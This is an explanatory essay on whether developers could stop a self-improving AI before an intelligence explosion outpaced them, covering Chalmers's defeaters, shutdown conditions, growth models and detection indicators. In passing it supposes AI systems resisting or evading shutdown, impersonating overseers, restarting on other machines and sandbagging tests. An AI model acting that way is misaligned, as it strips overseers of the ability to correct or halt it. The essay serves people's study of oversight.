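# Could Creators Stop or Ignore a Self-Improving AI Before Its Growth Ran Away?

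## The claim that creators would stop a self-improving AI

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up in AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would supposedly happen through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same work better. The loop could be one program rewriting its own code, as popular accounts tend to describe it, or it could just as well be thousands of copies of one model helping a company's engineers to train the next. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, lists among its defenders the statistician I. J. Good, the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. The fear is that such a process would soon leave its makers unable to understand or correct what they had made.

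A common reply is that somebody would turn a self-improving AI off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and quotes a 2016 speaker who asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and then whether they wouldn't shut the computers down. The paper credits Blake Richards and colleagues with a longer version, which lists several points at which people could step in before a superintelligence (an AI far beyond any human) could do mass harm. One is when a government sets out to build the weapons that the AI would control.

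Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has offered the same idea as advice. He said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). When the interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, suggested that such a system might be able to counter the attempt, Schmidt answered that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, at least metaphorically (Fox Business, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*). His answer did not quite address whether the system could prevent the unplugging.

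### Turing's power switch and Good's proviso

The idea of switching off a machine that outthinks people is older than the intelligence explosion argument. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Turing allowed that they could perhaps keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". This wording comes from Turing's own script. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found that no recording of the broadcast survives.

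The remark is a concession rather than a proposal. The clause begins with "even if", and Turing's point was that humans would feel humbled as a species whether or not the switch worked. He never discussed whether it would. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) considers the broadcast alongside another talk from about the same year, in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Readers disagree about how far Turing was joking; Gonçalves thinks the irony had a serious purpose. On either reading, Turing offers little support for the view that a power switch would be enough to stop a self-improving AI.

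The standard argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would not need to invent anything else after building the first ultraintelligent machine.

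Good attached a condition to that last claim, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave this condition out, including the one that opens Chalmers's paper on the subject. The condition is odd because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they would need some grounds for trusting it before they could trust its instructions. Good's 1965 paper also opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and a developer who believes that has a strong reason not to switch the machine off.

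An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), described one way the loop could stall. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. But he noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

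### Chalmers's argument and what could defeat it

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into premises that a critic could deny one at a time. "AI" there means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, and Chalmers qualified each of the four with the words "absent defeaters":

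1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers supported the first premise by appealing to the prospect of emulating a brain in a computer and to the fact that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise rests on what he called extendible methods, which can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction, but programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm. If programming or machine learning yields AI, more work on the same method should yield AI+.

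The third premise applies Good's step repeatedly. An AI+ is better at designing AI than its creators were, so it can build a better system than they could, and that system can build a better one still. This requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

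Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the later steps. Someone can therefore accept all four lines of his argument without accepting that an explosion would be too fast for people to interrupt.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Massimo Pigliucci mocked the phrase in an account of a talk by Chalmers published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He glossed it as "absent anything that may get in the way" and complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The printed paper does define them, though only by comparison with humans and mice. It also limits what counts as a defeater, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that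 prevents an explosion counted. Diminishing returns, for instance, would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

Chalmers sorted the possible failures into three kinds. With structural obstacles, no ability feeds on itself enough to cause an explosion. Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the returns may diminish. With correlation obstacles, some ability does explode, such as programming, but the abilities people care about do not rise with it. With manifestation obstacles, which are the defeaters, the capacity for an explosion exists but nobody exercises it.

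Chalmers assumed that anyone with a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use that capacity, so defeaters come in two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention. Most people may no longer want to build AI+ as it comes closer, or governments may block it by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubted that they could do so indefinitely. The machines might also be disinclined to build successors, either because their designers made them so or because an AI+ worked out, like Good's selfish machine, that a successor was against its interests.

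Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters at all. To reply that creators would switch the system off is to predict a motivational defeater. Even if that prediction is correct, the argument stands, because it already makes an exception for defeaters.

The motivational label, however, covers only part of what the creators need. While humans do the designing, their reluctance is enough, since a laboratory can stop its own work by declining to train the next model. Once an AI+ does the designing, the creators also need the means to create an unfavourable circumstance for it, such as by cutting off its power.

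Chalmers noted that people who expect an explosion could reply that a single AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+ is enough to overcome every motivational defeater. He thought this might well be correct if that system were the first AI+, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it. The switch-off reply tends to obscure how widespread restraint would have to be. Every group able to build such a system must hold back, and afterwards so must the systems themselves, unless someone is strong enough to restrain any exception.

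### Halt, disregard and resistance

The claim that creators would "switch it off or ignore it" combines two different acts. Stopping a system means ceasing to train or run it, temporarily or permanently, while ignoring it means leaving its proposals unused as it keeps running. Suppose a model suggests a better way of training its successor. Its developers can shut the model down or simply not act on the suggestion. Ignoring the suggestion is easy and requires no off switch, but it works only while the model depends on people to carry out its ideas. If the model has permission to start training runs itself, the developers must withdraw that permission or stop the model. There are also intermediate options, such as slowing the clock of a sealed simulation, which Chalmers suggested.

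Evidence that a system ignored an order is not in itself evidence that it would resist being shut down. A system ignores its creators if it continues a task after they tell it to stop. It resists if it acts to prevent, delay or undo its own shutdown, whether or not it is hostile or wishes to live. A frozen word processor ignores every key its user presses, but unplugging the computer still stops it. Unplugging would not be enough if a program had already arranged for another computer to restart it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A system that ignores a typed instruction fails that standard, but its creators may still be able to halt it easily.

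### What the check needs

The 2016 speaker asked two questions, one about noticing a self-improving AI and one about turning it off. At least five things have to go right for a halt to prevent an intelligence explosion.

1. The creators notice in time. They have to recognise that the system is improving itself, or spreading, while a halt would still work. How long that leaves them depends on how fast the system's abilities grow.
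2. They choose to act. Someone with authority has to prefer stopping to continuing, probably when the system is more useful than it has ever been and the evidence of danger is incomplete.
3. They have the means. The switch has to reach every running copy. It also has to deal with the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has a copy of them and enough computers can run the model again.
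4. The system does not thwart them, whether by resisting the shutdown or by talking them out of it.
5. Rivals do not simply carry on. A halt at one company ends that company's loop and nobody else's.

If the creators ignore the system rather than stop it, the third item changes. They don't need a switch, but they must be sure that the system cannot act on its own proposals.

Agreement on a shutdown, the means to carry it out and the system's resistance to it are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In a comment on the forum post *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*, a reader pointed out that the people in charge of unplugging would have to communicate over a network that the AI systems could not access, and that somebody would have to build that network before the self-improvement began. Without it, a system might impersonate the people trying to agree on a shutdown.

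Chalmers saw problems with the fifth condition even when a machine does the restraining. *The Singularity: A Reply* discusses AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would watch for and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks. Such a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so Chalmers expected that by the time one exists, there will also be an ordinary system one level more intelligent. A single breakaway project before the nanny was ready could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration, perhaps with worldwide coordination on an enormous scale.

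### Multiplying the chances

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a probability of 0.8. Nobody has measured any of them. If they are independent of one another, the chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A pessimist can stop there: five fairly comfortable steps have produced a check that fails two times in three. An optimist will answer that an explosion has several stages and that the creators need to succeed at only one of them. With three independent chances, each at 0.33, the probability that at least one works is

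1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70.

Both sums are correct, and both lean on independence, which neither side is entitled to assume.

The probabilities of the five conditions can always be multiplied if each is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. People rarely estimate that and instead estimate each condition by itself. Five separate estimates of 0.8 are compatible with a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if all the failures fall in the same cases, and 0 if they never coincide, because five separate failures at 0.2 each account for every case. Some common causes raise the joint probability. Slow growth gives people longer to notice, argue and find the switch, and a company with good monitoring has probably rehearsed a shutdown as well. Other links lower it, since a developer cautious enough to stop early may have bolder rivals who will carry on.

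The optimist's three chances also share causes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where control is easy and each condition has a probability of 0.95, or one where control is hard and each has a probability of 0.65. The average is still 0.8. Suppose also that everything is independent within each world.

| | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition holds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
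| All five hold on one attempt | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| At least one of three attempts works | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

A single attempt now has a 0.44 chance of working, compared with the pessimist's 0.33. Treating three attempts as independent would put the chance that at least one works at 0.83, but in this model it is 0.65, because each failure is evidence of being in the hard world. After one failure, the probability of being in the hard world rises from 0.5 to about 0.8, and the chance that the second attempt works drops to 0.25.

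The model also leaves out how a failed attempt could affect later ones. An attempt that comes too late may leave the system better able to defeat the next one, or make another attempt impossible. It may also prompt people to fix the alarms and install the switch, so that later attempts go better. An optimist who counts three chances assumes that people will survive the early failures, which is most plausible while the systems are still weak, and will act on them. A pessimist who calculates the odds for only one attempt assumes that there will be no chance to try again after the first serious failure.

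## How much time there would be to react

How much time creators would have depends on how quickly each AI model could help build a better one, and recent research on that speed looks mostly at software. New chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost as soon as its training ends. Chan, Winter and colleagues, whose group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think software advances alone could produce an intelligence explosion, although they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

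### How the loop would run

The loop starts when AI systems take over research tasks from people. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Every task AI takes over enlarges the company's research workforce, because the company can run many copies of a model at once. The larger workforce finds better training methods, better data and more efficient ways to run models. The same chips can then run more copies or train a more capable model, which enlarges the workforce again.

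Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

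Older technologies have feedback loops like this too. For example, engineers use computers to design better chips, but people have done most of the work in each round. As AI does more of that work, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the research that leads to the next one.

### The returns to research effort

A bigger workforce may not speed up progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research effort, r, measure the net effect as the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If software becomes twice as good, r is 1, and if it becomes four times as good, r is 2.

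The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper derives the effect of r from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of software, for example how much work a model can do on a given number of chips, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here β says how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ says how much extra researchers help when they all work at the same time. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A and dividing both sides by A gives

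growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β),

where c is a constant. Since r is λ/β, the exponent λ − β is the same as β(r − 1). If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and each gain slows the next. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r is 1.4, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before.

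| Months taken by | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 14.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 3rd doubling | 18.2 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 4th doubling | 22.4 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 5th doubling | 27.6 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 10th doubling | 78 | 12 | 1.0 |
| All ten doublings | 363 | 120 | 46 |

Ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, take thirty years in the left-hand column and less than four in the right-hand one. With r at 1.4, even an endless series of doublings takes only about 50 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation. Nobody expects this to happen, and the equation must stop describing reality before then.

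In the right-hand column, most of the time passes before much has changed, which would make it hard to react. The pace of progress doubles after about 25 months, reaches ten times its starting value after about 45 months, and reaches a hundred times after 49.

Chan and colleagues use a shorter first doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in training efficiency. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. With these figures, progress is ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. By the same equation, the pace doubles after nine or ten months, and it later rises from ten times today's pace to a hundred times in less than two months.

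### How well anyone knows r

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with gains in software efficiency in three fields. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

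The time to react varies widely even within the range of central estimates. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace increases tenfold after about 31 months when r is 1.2, but after 9 months when r is 1.9. The time also depends on λ. At a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Economists usually cap λ at 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens Chan and colleagues' 17 months to about 23.

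Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data is weak. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from another, such as the residual connections in language models, which came from computer vision. They also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computing power and got a value just below 1. Chan and colleagues add that all these estimates come from years when companies were also buying far more chips. Some software improvements help only at large scale, so r could be lower once the supply of chips stops growing. It could also be higher, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

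A newer estimate is almost exactly on the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research a given chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires the returns to both to exceed 1. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

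Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli points out that this figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. It does show how little we can conclude from the data. Even if r is above the threshold, at 1.07, growth accelerates slowly at first. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the pace takes about seven years to rise tenfold.

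These estimates of r all concern what would happen if research effort kept growing with the software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate roughly that, for progress to keep accelerating this way, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point when spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, so the true figure is probably lower, but they think it is rising. On this evidence,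 a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026.

### What else could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already part of r, through β, but the equation leaves out everything research needs besides researchers. The most serious omission is probably computing power for experiments, because millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a fixed number of chips.

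In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, scarce computing power eventually limits research however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then have set one off.

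One study collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It used them to estimate σ, a measure of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. The basic model gave a σ of 2.58. But when the study counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of total computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

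Neither number deserves much weight. The dataset has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This nearly assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, even though the second estimate depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three.

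Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, where σ equals 1. They guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing power, which would cut the effective value of r by two-thirds. Even their highest central estimate, 1.89, would fall to about 0.63, so the loop would fade.

Software progress could become alarmingly fast even if a computing bottleneck kept it from accelerating forever. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula to work through a case where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is now. Progress would level off at that pace, which is three times the pace reached in 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

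Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models get around this by making many attempts, which are checked automatically, and learning from the results. Much AI research suits this method because a program can measure whether a change speeds up training. The method is often less suitable for biology, where checking an attempt may require laboratory work.

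A loop that relies on automatic checks might improve only the abilities that a computer can score. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it resembles Chalmers's correlation obstacles. They also expect temporary spurts. If AI can improve only one of two processes that training needs, the other soon takes up most of the resources and progress stalls. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

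Tasks that only people can do would have a similar effect. Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can go faster but the remaining tenth cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. That limit holds only if the remaining tenth never shrinks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the models complete in 50 per cent of attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the research work that until then required people. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, which may not be true of tasks that need judgement or originality.

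### Training runs and Ord's generation time

Large training runs can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that AI could shorten training runs and experiments as it improves. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention these workarounds but do not know how much they can help.

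Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why the length of each round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time, matters so much. The equation above assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly, but in reality it has to wait for the next round. In an old thought experiment by Solomonoff, AI researchers work on faster chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because the rounds become shorter without limit. If every round takes at least a month, there are at most 48 rounds in four years, and 48 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large each one is.

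Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, but never close to vertical. The growth rate would rise from its human-speed level as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the software nears some limit. Ord does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

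Long training runs give people a chance to intervene, because after each run somebody can decide whether to use the new model for research. But at ten times the earlier pace, a three-month run would correspond to 30 months of progress, so each new model would be much further ahead of its predecessor than any new model is now. Some self-improvement loops don't need long runs, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself in seconds. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

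### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Defenders of the singularity need rapid growth to continue until machines exceed people in intelligence by roughly as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs more evidence than they have given, because research usually gets harder over time. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research.

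Defenders of the feedback argument can accept all of this. The chip industry kept up its rate of progress by adding researchers, and they argue that AI would add them automatically. The outcome depends on whether AI would add them faster than ideas get harder to find, which is what r measures.

Thorstad argues more convincingly that growth at one time is weak evidence about growth later. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the past with a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, who would have designed nothing like a computer. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Ord uses mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that without strong assumptions about the shape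 of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

Thorstad also argues that ability rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Ord notes that the chess and Go results depend on the scale, because the usual rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength. A steady rise in rating is therefore also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord's reply does not cover weather forecasts or establish which scale matters for designing AI.

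Creators could run out of time long before machines exceeded people as people exceed mice, which Thorstad doubts will ever happen. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which make the software roughly 360 times as good. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought guesses that after AI has fully automated AI research, efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits. Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of recent progress. If this guess is even roughly right, the limits are too far away to prevent a tenfold pace, and creators could face years of progress in a matter of months.

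### Human delays at a faster pace

The simplest way to see how a faster pace would affect human decisions is to multiply the time they take by the speedup. The table uses a threefold pace, the tenfold pace from Chan and colleagues' calculation, and the thirtyfold cap from the computing bottleneck. It applies each to half an hour to act on an alarm, the 15 days California allows developers to report a critical safety incident, and the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

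| Delay | Equivalent at 3 times the pace | At 10 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| 15 days | 45 days | 150 days | 450 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 600 days | 1,800 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 900 days | 2,700 days |

The figures show how much progress, at today's pace, would fit into each delay if research continued throughout. If a developer instead stops its research by holding back the new model for 60 to 90 days, it gives up those 600 to 900 days of progress, and a rival that doesn't wait may gain them. If the model keeps working while people discuss it, its successors may already have overtaken it before they finish.

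At three times today's pace, existing institutions would be under strain but could probably still make decisions. A report that arrives after 15 days would be as out of date as one that takes six weeks now. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 thought even this much acceleration unlikely. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing power, which counts both chips and software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 8 per cent.

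At ten times today's pace, a company would have time to carry out a decision to stop a system but not much time to reach one. If an engineer already had the authority to stop it and clear instructions about when to do so, a thirty-minute response would allow only as much progress as five hours does today. But software that now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months would double about every two weeks, so the system would become about twice as efficient during a 15-day investigation. The company would therefore have to decide in advance what evidence should trigger a halt and who can order one. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about governments, whose normal procedures would be too slow.

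If the pace also kept rising as the equation predicts, it would go from tenfold to more than a hundredfold before a two-month review ended. The frictions, especially the long training runs, make this unlikely. Bostrom's "fast takeoff", over minutes, hours or days, would leave people no time to deliberate, and only an automatic cut-off could act in time. Such a takeoff would also need a loop with almost no waiting for training or experiments, and none of these studies has found one. The loop they describe takes months or years, and people would have most of that time to react before the pace doubled.

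## Noticing that self-improvement has begun

Creators can use that time only if they realise that the loop has started. Better models alone would not show this, because models improved for decades while people did all the research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI system from its improver, which is whatever proposes changes to the system, tests them and decides which to keep. At an AI company, the improver is the whole research operation, including its staff, models, code and computers. Progress becomes recursive when better systems make the improver more effective. Test scores can rise even when the research operation has not improved, so creators would have to measure the operation as well as its products.

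Self-improvement may not begin on any particular day. AI's share of the research work at Anthropic grew over several months, and any percentage chosen to mark the start of self-improvement would be arbitrary. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely, and they leave the definition to future work. Creators can order a halt without knowing an exact starting date, but they need evidence that is strong enough to persuade somebody and that arrives while a halt would still work.

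### What a company could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. One of the most direct is the pace of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a given test score takes than it did a year earlier. If a score now takes half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Automated research should produce a large and lasting rise in this pace, but the pace varies widely with the choice of test. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a model to a fixed standard falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the standard, although cheaper hardware explains part of the fall.

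AI's share of the work is easier to count but harder to interpret. AI wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, but models could write all of the code while people still chose every experiment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest asking staff how they use AI in major decisions, such as which research to pursue or whether to start a training run. They also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and listing what AI systems may do without human approval. The list may especially help anyone planning a halt, because a company that lets a model start training runs by itself has removed one chance for a person to refuse.

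Tests of research ability can give earlier warning, since a company can run them before it puts a model to work. They include replicating published papers and picking which of several ideas to try. But most existing tests cover software engineering, and real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback. Models also quickly reach the top of a test's range. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests by early 2026, so those tests could no longer measure gains. A more informative experiment would compare AI working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams. If people no longer improved the results, the company would have good reason to think AI could run much of the loop without them. Such experiments are expensive because the people in them have to be skilled researchers.

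Automated research would also be visible in how a company uses its computing power and research budget. Automated researchers need computing power to run, so more of the company's computing power would go to internal use of its own models, and computing would take up more of the research budget compared with salaries. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think a company could calculate both figures fairly easily. But spending on computing also rises when a company trains larger models, so neither figure is strong evidence by itself.

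They recommend reading the indicators together for this reason. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the company has a clearer reason to worry than either trend alone would give. Defect counts arrive late, though, because someone has to find the defects first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody knows what value of such a measure indicates too much risk. Anthropic has published figures on productivity, on AI's role in development and on its own ability to oversee AI agents, but it has not proposed values that would trigger limits.

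Tests can also underestimate a model's ability. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its evaluations before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose. Records of how much research has sped up would partly make up for these problems, because they don't depend on a model's test performance.

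### Capability thresholds for AI research

The leading companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said in advance they will act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to cross the threshold for AI research. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches "double the rate of progress" Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. That doubled rate must also be twice the fastest the company has observed over at least three generations of models without such help, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause.

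Anthropic means a doubling in the growth of AI's overall abilities, which is a harder standard to meet than doubling its researchers' productivity. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold. The table shows what the company would see over shorter periods.

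| Time observed | Gain at the normal rate | Gain at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 12 months | 9-fold | 81-fold |

The difference would be obvious after a year. After three months, the company would have to distinguish a 1.7-fold gain from a threefold one, which would be hard because the measured rate can differ a hundredfold between tests and gains come in jumps as new models finish training.

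Progress could speed up considerably while a company waited for clearer data. In the calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues, the pace doubles nine or ten months after full automation. If the company then spent three months confirming the doubling, the pace would reach nearly three times its starting level. After six months, it would be more than five times that level. Anthropic would not have to wait, because its threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It would also have seen AI take over more and more of the research before full automation.

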